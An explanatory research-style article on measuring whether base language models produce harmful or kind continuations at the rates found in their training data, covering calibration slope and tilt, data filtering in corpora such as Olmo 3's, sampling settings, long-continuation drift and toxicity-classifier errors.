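# Whether base models' harmful and prosocial continuations track training-data frequencies

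## What it would mean for a model to match its training data

A base model is a large language model that has been trained only to predict the next token. Given an opening, it writes a continuation, such as the rest of a news story, the next reply in a forum thread, or the second half of a computer program. Most people never use a base model, because developers usually put it through post-training first, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and discourages insults, threats and help with crimes. A base model's training text contains a great deal of both cruelty and kindness, and both appear in its continuations.

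The default expectation is that a base model produces harmful and prosocial continuations about as often as they appear in similar contexts in its training text. A model that does this is a neutral predictor. If a model's continuations are crueller or kinder than its data, the difference needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that the model has a preference of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two ends of a dispute about this. On one view, an agent with its own aims underlies the text, while on the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs characters without favouring any of them.

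Researchers can test whether a model matches its training data by comparing two rates, without asking the model anything. The data rate is the share of training text, in a specified kind of context, that has some property, such as being abusive. The model rate is the share of the model's continuations, in the same kind of context, that has the same property. To measure the model rate, researchers generate many continuations, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and count how many have the property.

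### Why a perfect learner copies frequencies

In next-token training, software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was close to 1, and it grows as the probability approaches zero. It contains no term for whether the token was rude, kind or true. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss a little smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

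Marks and colleagues give a small example of what such prediction involves. They had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an office story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the finished story David gives her a lukewarm reference. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a corpus contained thousands of stories like this, that David undercut Linda in a share p of them, and that he helped her in the rest. The model gives the betrayal a probability q. Its loss is −log q when the betrayal comes and −log(1 − q) when it doesn't, so its average loss is

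L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The loss is therefore lowest at q = p, so the best prediction gives each of David's actions a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

If the harmful ending has a data rate of 3%, the average loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.135 for a model that gives it a probability of 3%, 0.148 for one that gives it 1%, and 0.139 for one that gives it 4.9%. A model that gave it no probability at all would have an infinite loss the first time the ending appeared. Next-token training therefore penalizes too little harm as well as too much. But the penalty can be small. Moving from 3% to 4.9% increases the probability of the harmful ending by more than half, yet raises the average loss by only about 0.004. The argument guarantees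 a match only for a perfect learner, and a real one could modestly distort the frequency of rare events with little increase in loss.

Real text has more than two possible endings, since tens of thousands of tokens could come next, but the average loss at each position is still lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which those tokens follow that opening. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so a model that matches the token frequencies at every step also matches the frequencies of whole continuations.

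The bigger complication is that p is hard to determine. Any opening longer than a sentence or so probably occurs once in the corpus or never, which is too few times to estimate a frequency. The model has to generalise from openings that resemble it. To estimate a data rate, a researcher has to do something similar and decide which openings to group together, such as all stories about job references or all stories about colleagues. Two researchers who group them differently can get different data rates for the same model, and one may find a match where the other finds a discrepancy.

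### Three questions about matching

A model could match its training data in its overall rate of harmful or prosocial continuations, in its rate after a given opening, or in how its rate changes when someone changes the data. It can match in one of these ways without matching in the others.

If half of a corpus comes from football forums, where 9% of replies are abusive, and half from recipe sites, where 1% are, the overall rate is 5%. A model that wrote abuse 5% of the time in both contexts would match the overall rate, but it would write too little abuse for the forums and too much for the recipe sites. Conversely, a model that matched the rate in each context could seem to exaggerate. If 80% of the test openings came from the forums, it would write abuse 7.4% of the time, which is higher than the corpus average only because the test has a larger share of forum text than the corpus.

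Both comparisons use one existing model and one existing corpus, so neither shows that the corpus is the reason for the model's behaviour. A model might write abuse after 9% of football openings because 9% of the football replies in its corpus were abusive, or because it learned a general hostility from other text that happens to produce the same rate. Distinguishing these explanations requires training a second model on a corpus where 18% of football replies are abusive and checking whether the model's rate doubles. This comparison is the most informative but also the most expensive, because it requires training models from scratch.

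### Slope and tilt

Percentages are an awkward scale for all this. A rise from 3% to 6% is a doubling, while a rise from 50% to 53% is hardly noticeable, and nothing can rise from 97% by more than three points. Log-odds avoid the problem. The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −3.5 at 3% and about +3.5 at 97%. With a data rate p and a model rate q for each of many contexts, a researcher can fit a straight line:

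logit(q) = a + b logit(p)

Here b is the slope, which measures how strongly the model rate changes with the data rate, and a is the tilt, which is any shift towards one kind of content that remains after accounting for the slope. A neutral predictor has b = 1 and a = 0.

Medical statisticians check risk scores with nearly the same line, whose parameters they call Cox's calibration slope and intercept. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study of deaths in Ontario, regresses the observed outcomes on the logit of the predicted probabilities and treats a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 as good calibration. That regression runs from prediction to outcome, whereas the line above runs from the data to the model. If the medical slope is β and the medical intercept is α, then b = 1/β and a = −α/β, at least when the points lie exactly on the line.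 *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* associates a medical slope below 1 with overconfident predictions, which corresponds to a b above 1.

Slope and tilt distort rates in quite different ways:

| Data rate | Neutral predictor (b = 1, a = 0) | Tilt only (b = 1, a = 0.5) | Steep slope only (b = 1.43, a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
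| 50% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 97% | 97% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

A tilt of 0.5 raises every rate. A slope of 1.43 makes rare outcomes rarer and common ones more common, and leaves a rate of 50% unchanged. (A perfect learner with two outcomes would show this slope at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens over unlikely ones.) If amplification means any model rate more extreme than the data rate, whatever the cause, both distortions count as amplification at 97%. At 3%, the tilt raises the rate and the slope lowers it. So if a study covers only contexts full of abuse, and the continuations contain even more abuse, its results can't distinguish a tilt from a slope.

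A study that looks only at rare harms has a worse problem. If researchers test the model in the last column, which has no tilt, only in contexts where the data rate is 3%, they have no spread of data rates from which to estimate a slope. They would naturally assume a slope of 1 and estimate the shift. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* calls this intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, "calibration in the large". The estimate would be a tilt of −1.5, which would wrongly suggest a strong aversion to harm. Testing the same model only at 97% would give +1.5, wrongly suggesting an equally strong attraction.

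If the data rates are rough estimates, their error tends to flatten the fitted line, so a perfectly neutral model can appear to have a slope b below 1. When b differs from 1, the tilt a is the shift at a data rate of 50%. Few kinds of harm are that common in ordinary text, so estimating a often requires extending the line well beyond the points used to fit it.

### What a preference predicts

Now suppose that a model predicts perfectly but also has a simple preference for harm. One way to write this down is to take the probability of each harmful continuation, multiply it by some constant k, and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. The odds of harm in every context are then k times the odds in the data. Take logarithms:

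logit(q) = log k + logit(p)

This is the calibration line with a slope of 1 and a tilt of log k. A tilt of 0.5 corresponds to k = 1.65.

The constant is the same in every context because the preference is for harm in general, whatever the subject. If a model wrote too much abuse after football openings and nowhere else, it would probably have learned something wrong about football forums. A preference for harm should also appear in recipes, court reports and letters between siblings, wherever a harmful continuation is possible, with the same sign and roughly the same size. A preference for good should have an equally consistent effect in the opposite direction, but researchers would have to measure kindness separately, since most text is neither kind nor cruel and less cruelty need not mean more kindness.

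The simple version of a preference is the natural place to start, because it makes a definite prediction that could prove false. A preference could also be more complicated and appear only in certain situations.

A shared tilt doesn't prove a preference, because filtering the training data can produce exactly the same line. For example, a filter might remove 40% of the harmful texts in every context and nothing else. If 30 of 1,000 texts with the same kind of opening are harmful, the filter removes 12 and leaves 18 out of 988, or 1.8%. In a context where 500 of 1,000 texts are harmful, it removes 200 and leaves 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. In both contexts the odds of harm fall to 0.6 times their old value, which on the log-odds scale is a tilt of about −0.5 with a slope of exactly 1.

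A perfectly neutral predictor trained on the filtered text will therefore appear to prefer good continuations when compared with the unfiltered text. Repeating harmless pages has the same effect. If they appeared seven times in training and harmful pages once, the odds of harm would fall to a seventh everywhere, a tilt of −1.9. Distinguishing these cases from a real preference requires knowledge of the training text, because no amount of sampling from the model can separate them.

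### The text a model actually learned from

The right comparison is with a model's effective training distribution, which is the text it was trained on after filtering, repetition and reweighting. This distribution can differ greatly from the raw corpus.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, and further rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. After they removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained, less than 4% of the original number.

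The remaining pages weren't weighted equally either. A classifier gave each page a quality score, and most of the datasets used as its examples of good text were chat or instruction data, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Pages that read like an assistant's answers therefore probably scored well. Within each of 24 topics, the pipeline could discard low-scoring pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times. In one curve that Ettinger and colleagues show, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. They also chose the proportions of topics by training many tiny models and checking which mixes improved benchmark results, which raised science and software far above their share of the web.

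Apart from the blocklist, these steps are meant to select for usefulness rather than decency, but they could still change the rate of abuse considerably. If insults are more common on pages that score badly, a quality filter will lower the rate of insults, whether or not anyone intended it to.

After 5.9 trillion tokens of this mixture, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a second stage of next-token training on 100 billion tokens that depart even further from the raw web. Based on Ettinger and colleagues' token counts, 6.1% of this stage is instruction data, meaning requests paired with suitable answers, and about 8% is thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some assistants write before they answer. In total, about 57% of the tokens come from data the team labels synthetic, and just over a quarter come from web pages. Assistants such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote part of the synthetic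 text. Where the instruction data came as conversations, the team joined the messages with blank lines and left out the special markers used in post-training, so the format does little to distinguish them from other text.

Instruction data and thinking traces together make up only about a quarter of one per cent of the text in Olmo 3's base training, but they come near the end. Ettinger and colleagues kept such data out of the first stage partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results, then deliberately included it in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A simple average over all tokens may therefore understate how much this text matters, and there is no agreed way to weight it.

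Olmo 3's predecessor, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also had a specialised mix of data late in pretraining. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning data, which is normally used in post-training, as part of the pretraining data for another model, Soofi S.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, show how far developers can take this when safety is the aim. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful pages, producing over 100 billion tokens of safer versions. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is sad. They turned other harmful pages into dialogues in which someone asks for something dangerous and receives a polite refusal, then turned those dialogues into articles with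 a moral lesson. All of this text went into pretraining. A model that learned from it and declined to continue a threat would be matching its data, but would seem more prosocial than its data if it were compared with the original web pages.

A base model from 2025 or 2026 has had no post-training, but its training data may well include text written by post-trained models. If those models tend to be polite, the base model can learn that tendency from the data. The effect should be largest after openings that resemble a question to an assistant, so other openings are better for studying how a model reflects the ordinary web.

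### Models with open corpora

Outsiders can't check any of this for most models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. None of the 27 releases that publish little beyond their weights met the criterion for stating which domains the data came from. Only three of the 14 more open releases met it, although all 14 gave enough access to the data to meet the criterion for replicability. An open corpus usually comes without a summary of its contents, so anyone who wants a data rate has to measure it from the text.

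The main candidates, as of late 2026, are these:

- Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues released the mixes used in each stage of base training as well as the larger pools behind them, so a researcher can measure the text before and after reweighting. They also provide a sample of 150 billion tokens for people who can't process six trillion. An online tool called OlmoTrace, which Ai2 (2025) describes, finds training documents that contain the same wording as a model's output. That helps to spot copying, though matching strings won't give a rate of cruelty.
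- Olmicro, five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, calls them fully open and presents them as an up-to-date counterpart to Pythia, a widely used research suite from 2023. Their shared recipe makes it possible to see whether slope or tilt changes with size.
- Marin, an open development project. Its latest model, Snowball, trained on ten trillion tokens, and Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that everything needed to reproduce it is public.
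- K2 Horizon, six models from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Reuters, in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, reported that the release includes training data and intermediate checkpoints.
- Apertus and the earlier K2-V2, which Ettinger and colleagues also class as fully open.

Soofi S is mostly open, but its data include a commercially licensed German corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, with a record of each document. These models are far from the state of the art, but unlike modern mixes, their training data can't contain ChatGPT output, so none of their politeness can come from it.

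## How sampling and imperfect learning shift the rates

Researchers can measure how often harmful or prosocial text appears in an open corpus, but a model with no preferences can still produce such text at a different rate, and the difference can be mistaken for a preference. The sampler, the program that picks the tokens, usually has settings that change the model's probabilities before it picks. The probabilities are also slightly wrong to begin with, and these errors can grow in long continuations.

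### Temperature

Most samplers have a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives token i a probability rᵢ, the sampler uses

sᵢ = rᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks the most likely token almost every time, and at very high T all tokens become almost equally likely.

With only two tokens to choose from, a harmful one with probability r and a harmless one with probability 1 − r, the sum cancels out of the odds:

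s / (1 − s) = (r / (1 − r))^(1/T)

logit(s) = (1/T) logit(r)

For a perfect learner, r equals the data rate, so this is the calibration line with a slope of 1/T and no tilt. At T = 0.7 the slope is 1.43, as in the previous section, and a rate of 3% becomes 0.7%. A temperature above 1 flattens the line. At T = 1.3 the slope is 0.77, and 3% becomes 6.5%.

Real choices involve thousands of tokens, and temperature can then produce a tilt as well. Suppose that n equally likely insults share the probability r, and m equally likely harmless words share the rest. The same formula gives

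logit(s) = (1/T) logit(r) − (1/T − 1) log(n/m)

The last term, the tilt, works against whichever side has more possible wordings when T is below 1. If ten insults share a probability of 30% and one polite word has the other 70%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the insults to 10%. A single insult with the same 30% would fall only to 23%. A low temperature can even make text less safe, contrary to the usual expectation. If one insult has a probability of 3% and a thousand harmless words share the remaining 97%, the insult is the most likely single token, and a temperature of 0.7 raises its probability to 12%.

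### Truncation

Other settings remove tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. Both methods then rescale what remains. If V is the set of tokens kept,

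sᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ∈V rⱼ for tokens in V, and sᵢ = 0 for all others

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature alone leaves every token some chance. Truncation can reduce a token's chance to zero. Suppose an opening could be followed by three harmless words, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 12%, or by an insult with a probability of 3%. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler keeps all three harmless words, because the first two total only 85% and the third brings the total to 97%. It drops the insult, so a researcher could sample that position a million times without seeing it. The log-odds of a zero probability are minus infinity, so no finite slope or tilt can describe this change.

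For a choice between two tokens, the settings compare like this:

| Harmful token's learned probability | T = 0.7 | Top-p, threshold 0.9 | Top-k, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Truncation seldom brings the rate of harm over a whole passage to zero, because a threat can consist entirely of common words. Across many contexts, it roughly makes rare harms rarer and common ones more common. Rescaling also raises the probability of any harmful word that survives truncation. Few survive after ordinary openings, because toxic words are mostly in the unlikely tail of the distribution, as Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Leashing the Inner Demons*.

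Only sampling at T = 1 without truncation shows the distribution that the model learned. Many studies use other settings because they can produce more natural text. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters. Plain sampling produced text that was often incoherent and that had a lower probability under the model than human continuations of the same openings. Low temperatures led to repetition, while top-p sampling, which truncates the distribution, came closest to human text. However, a toxicity rate measured on truncated text depends on the sampler as well as the model.

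### Errors on rare text

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence on tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, to which the model gives too much total probability. This error comes from learning, and sampling only exposes it. In one account, summarised in *DiffSampling* (2025), a language model learns a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution, which spreads a little probability over everything to avoid an infinite loss. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) adds a structural source of error, the softmax bottleneck. The last layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the model can't represent every possible set of probabilities.

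The mixture has a simple effect on a rate of harm. If a share λ of the model's probability comes from smoothing, and a share u of the smoothing distribution is harmful, then

q = (1 − λ)p + λu

With λ = 5% and u = 1%, a data rate of 0.1% becomes 0.145%, a rate of 1% is unchanged, and a rate of 50% falls to 47.6%. The slope is below 1, and the line crosses the neutral line at 1% instead of 50%. A study that looked only at harms rarer than 1% would find harm above its data rate in every context. With the slope fixed at 1, it would report a tilt towards harm of about +0.37 at a data rate of 0.1%.

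Checking how well models learn rare text requires knowing its true probability, which is unknown for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore used an artificial language. They trained a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the language, so they could compute any sentence's exact probability. Then they trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it, and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000 sentences.

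The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. The link with rarity is more informative than the average shortfall, which is unavoidable because the mean of log(model probability / true probability) over sentences from the true distribution is negative for any imperfect model. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off well before the error disappeared.

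LeBrun and colleagues also damaged the test sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and found that the model gave too much probability to the badly damaged ones. The missing probability hadn't gone to common sentences. A neural network generated their artificial language, which they suspect has less structure than a real language. That probably made it easier to learn, so the errors on English could be larger.

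The effect of garbled text on the rate of harm depends on which sentences lose probability to it. If harmful and harmless sentences both lose 10% of theirs, a rate of 3% becomes 2.7%, because a classifier will usually count the garbled text as harmless. Discarding garbled continuations restores the 3%. But if harmful sentences are rarer and lose 20% while harmless ones lose 10%, the odds of harm fall to 0.89 times their true value, and discarding garbled continuations doesn't correct this tilt of −0.12. If the rarer kind of sentence in each context loses more, the distortion is a slope above 1, whereas plain smoothing produces a slope below 1.

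Duplicated text has a much steeper slope. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) searched text generated by models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters for exact copies of training text, mostly strings of 100 characters. A string that occurred ten times in the training data came out about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. For events this rare, log-odds and log-probabilities are nearly the same, so the slope is about 3. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the copying at every level of duplication, which shifted the whole curve by a tilt of about 1.1.

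These figures apply to exact strings, and Kandpal and colleagues found that only about one in a thousand 100-character stretches of generated text was copied from the training data. The figures matter for a hateful chain message that appears word for word on thousands of pages, but they are little help in estimating the overall rate of ordinary abuse, which people mostly put in their own words.

### Calibration on kinds of text

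A model's errors on individual sentences can cancel out across a whole class of sentences. It might underestimate the probability of one insult, overestimate that of another, and still write insults at the right rate. Recent evidence on this comes from question answering. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at T = 1 and used another language model to group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of samples in the largest group was the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were correct about 70% of the time.

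Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of the majority answer in those cases would reduce its loss, and training should already have made any such correction that is easy to learn. The correction is easy when the model's internal state at the start of an answer already determines how likely each kind of answer is. They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no such corrections left. The rest of the argument is supported by weaker theorems and by experiments.

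The theory applies to any way of sorting texts into classes, so in principle it covers sorting continuations into harmful and harmless. If abuse is easy to predict from the opening of a football thread, a base model should write it at close to the data rate. This is the best reason to expect a slope near 1 and a tilt near 0 from a well-trained base model, but it extrapolates from experiments that measured confidence in the majority answer. Harm is usually the minority outcome, and correcting a small error on a rare outcome barely reduces the loss.

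Models were also miscalibrated in two conditions where the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. One was post-training with reinforcement learning, so results from assistants don't carry over to base models. The other was step-by-step reasoning before the answer, even in base models, because the answer then depends on text the model hasn't written yet. Whether a long story turns cruel near the end also depends on unwritten text, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there either.

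### Drift over long continuations

During training, a model predicts each token from the corpus text before it, but during generation it relies increasingly on tokens sampled from its own predictions. If one of those tokens is odd, the model has to continue a passage unlike those it trained on. Its predictions are worse there, so another odd token becomes more likely.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares language models' perplexity on real text and on their own generations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real web text and 61.2 on its own long generations. The gap was smaller for a model trained on news sentences, whose perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7.

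They also give an example of how a nearly perfect predictor can do this. Imagine a model that matches the data exactly, except that at each token it has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of switching permanently to random words. On real text the flaw raises the average loss by only about 0.001 per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, 63% of its texts switch at some point. More generally, if ε is the average excess loss per token and N is the length of the continuation, an inequality that Braverman and colleagues use limits the error in a rate of harm to

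|q − p| ≤ √(Nε/2)

With ε = 0.001, the model rate could in the worst case be wrong by 22 percentage points after 100 tokens and 71 points after 1,000. Typical errors may be far smaller, but a low training loss doesn't rule out errors this large. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its own next token.

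Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a human-written story or the solution to a programming problem, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human text, but their entropy kept rising as they generated their own. For articles and stories, the gap between this entropy and the loss shrank so slowly with model size that, at a typical rate of improvement, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster for code.

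Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to words and ideas that appear only once in training. More data always adds more of them, so the model's chance of producing one and then going off course hardly falls. Lowering the temperature can reduce the entropy, but it worsens the fit to human text and, in a study of harm, reintroduces the slope of 1/T.

None of these experiments counted harmful text, and unpredictable text isn't necessarily harmful. If text after a derailment contains harm at a fixed rate u regardless of the opening, the mixture formula applies again. The share λ of derailed text grows as continuations get longer, so the slope falls further below 1.

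Drift can also create a tilt. Suppose that in real forum threads, a hostile sentence follows a calm one 1% of the time, and a calm sentence follows a hostile one 20% of the time. In the long run, the odds that a sentence is hostile are 1/20, a rate of 4.8%. If a model has learned 1.2% and 15% instead, its long-run odds are 1.2/15, a rate of 7.4%. Immediately after a calm opening, the model's chance of producing a hostile sentence is 1.2% rather than 1%, a shift of about 0.18 in log-odds. The shift grows to 0.47 as the thread continues. Errors in the other direction would make the model seem unusually peaceful.

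Drift builds up over the course of a continuation, so a researcher can look for it by comparing the model's rates at each position with those in human continuations of the same length. A discrepancy at the first token can't come from drift. A researcher can also avoid generation entirely by giving the model real text, adding up the probability it assigns to harmful next tokens, and comparing the total with how often such tokens actually follow. This removes the effects of both the sampler and drift, but it works only for harm that a single token can carry, such as a slur. Measuring threats in polite language still requires whole continuations.

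## Toxicity in the corpus and in unprompted text

Most measurements of harmful text concern toxicity, because software can score it cheaply and in bulk. Researchers usually use the Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1 to estimate how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more.

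The simplest way to compare a model with its corpus is to sample from the model without a prompt, giving it only the token that marks the start of a text. Its samples should then contain roughly the same mixture of subjects and styles as its training data, so a neutral predictor's rate of toxicity should equal the average for its corpus.

### Corpus counts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) measured toxicity in two collections of about eight million web documents each, both built from links posted on Reddit. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, 2.1% of documents were toxic. In WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, 4.3% were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. At least 3% of OpenWebText's documents came from links on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted, and those documents were much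 more toxic than the rest.

In WebText, the share of documents scoring 0.5 or above is similar for all eight Perspective attributes that Gehman and colleagues list, which include insults, threats and flirtation as well as toxicity. The shares range from 4.1% to 5.0%, compared with 1.4% to 7.9% in OpenWebText. Severe toxicity should be much rarer than ordinary toxicity, but in WebText it is nearly as common, at 4.1% compared with 4.3%. One possible explanation is that about 4% of WebText consists of unusual documents that score high on all eight attributes. If so, the 4.3% figure overstates the amount of abuse in the corpus. OpenAI has never released the full corpus, so outsiders can't easily check.

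Toxicity counts for other corpora vary widely. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) scored MassiveText, the mixture of web pages, books, news and code that DeepMind trained its Gopher models on. In *Cedille*, Müller and Laurent (2022) scored all 332 million documents in the French part of mC4, a multilingual web corpus, for toxicity before training a French model on it. They used Detoxify, a downloadable classifier, instead of Perspective.

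| Corpus | Texts scored | Classifier | Share toxic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Sentences | Perspective | 9.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| WebText | Documents | Perspective | 4.3% | Gehman and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | Documents | Perspective | 2.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| MassiveText | Passages of up to 100 tokens | Perspective | 0.8% | Rae and colleagues |
| MassiveText | Documents | Perspective | 0.6% | Rae and colleagues |
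| French mC4 | Documents | Detoxify | 0.25% | Müller and Laurent |

The table isn't a reliable ranking, because the length of the texts and the choice of classifier both affect the count. For example, one of the two figures for MassiveText is a third higher than the other. BookCorpus, the collection of books on which OpenAI trained GPT-1, may have a high rate partly because it was scored one sentence at a time. A character's outburst can make up most of a sentence, but it would hardly affect the score of a whole chapter.

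For the more recent FineWeb corpus, Maini and colleagues propose that developers publish a safety report card with every dataset. The card shows how a sample of the data is distributed over a six-point scale, from 0 for text suitable for everyone to 5 for text such as hate speech and violent threats. It also gives the frequency, per million tokens, of phrases associated with 14 categories of harm.

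The card covers more than rudeness, so its results aren't comparable with the percentages above. Mild profanity such as "damn" is enough for a score of 1, and amateur financial advice can score a 2. To score text for their own training runs, Maini and colleagues took the higher of two classifiers' scores, because they cared more about catching unsafe pages than about keeping safe ones. That is sensible for a filter, but it inflates an estimate of how much of the data is unsafe. The phrase counts are also limited because they count a phrase the same way whether it appears in a threat or in a history of threats.

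Their tests also suggest that a corpus can pass an older filter and still contain plenty of harmful text. They compared several classifiers with scores from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and found that the profanity checker used for the Pile, a popular corpus from 2020, performed very poorly.

### What the classifier gets wrong

Perspective's toxicity model was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, so it can miss politely worded cruelty. It also tends to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man" and to text in African American English.

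A bias like this distorts a comparison only a little if it affects the corpus and the samples equally. Gehman and colleagues provide some evidence that it might affect them equally. They estimated how likely each text was to be in African American English and correlated that with its toxicity score. The correlation was 0.16 for the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText, 0.21 for the second halves, and 0.15 for unprompted text from GPT-2.

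The accuracy of the scores is a bigger problem, because it seems to differ between human and generated text. Three of the paper's authors read 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 passages by GPT-2, and judged their toxicity. Their judgments correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 on the human text but only 0.65 on GPT-2's. Simple agreement fell from 88% to 80%. By a rough calculation, the gap between the correlations is almost three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance, although the gap in agreement could be. The correlation would also be lower if GPT-2's passages varied less in toxicity than the human documents.

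Lower accuracy can make a model look biased when it isn't. Let r be the true share of toxic texts, t the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

m = t r + f (1 − r)

Suppose that 2% of the human texts and 2% of the model's texts are really toxic, and that the classifier catches 80% of the toxic texts in each set. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless human texts, the measured data rate is 2.6%. If GPT-2's odd phrasing raises the false alarm rate to 3%, the measured model rate is 4.5%, and a neutral model appears to have a tilt of about 0.6 towards toxicity. If the false alarm rate stays at 1% but the classifier catches only half of GPT-2's toxic texts, the measured model rate is 2.0%, and the model appears to tilt slightly away from toxicity. The correlations don't show which kind of error is more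 common. When the rates being compared are small, people therefore need to read a sample from both sets, including some texts that the classifier called harmless.

The choice of statistic also matters, because two mean toxicity scores can differ without any difference in the amount of real abuse. Perspective's developers calibrated its scores as probabilities. If that calibration held for MassiveText, the mean score of 0.098 would imply that almost 10% of passages are toxic, but only 0.8% score above 0.5. The calibration evidently doesn't carry over from news comments to a general corpus. Most of the mean comes from small scores on inoffensive text, since the passages above 0.5 can contribute at most 0.008 of the 0.098.

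Finally, Perspective's scores can change over time because Jigsaw updates the models behind the service. Jigsaw doesn't publish those models, so old results are hard to reproduce, which is why Müller and Laurent chose Detoxify. A researcher who uses Perspective to compare a corpus with a model's output has to score both at the same time.

### GPT-2 without a prompt

Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 unprompted samples from each of five language models, with up to 20 tokens per sample, a temperature of 1 and top-p truncation at 0.9. For GPT-2, they reported a toxicity probability of 0.33 over 25 samples, which is the chance that at least one of them scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. They didn't directly report the share of samples that were toxic.

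This sounds like a model that is toxic a third of the time, but the rate per sample is much lower. If each sample is toxic with probability s, then all 25 are harmless with probability (1 − s)^25, so the toxicity probability P is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^25

and therefore

s = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25)

With P = 0.33, s is 1 − 0.67^(1/25), or about 1.6%. For GPT-2-medium, the next size up, P was 0.45, which gives 2.4%.

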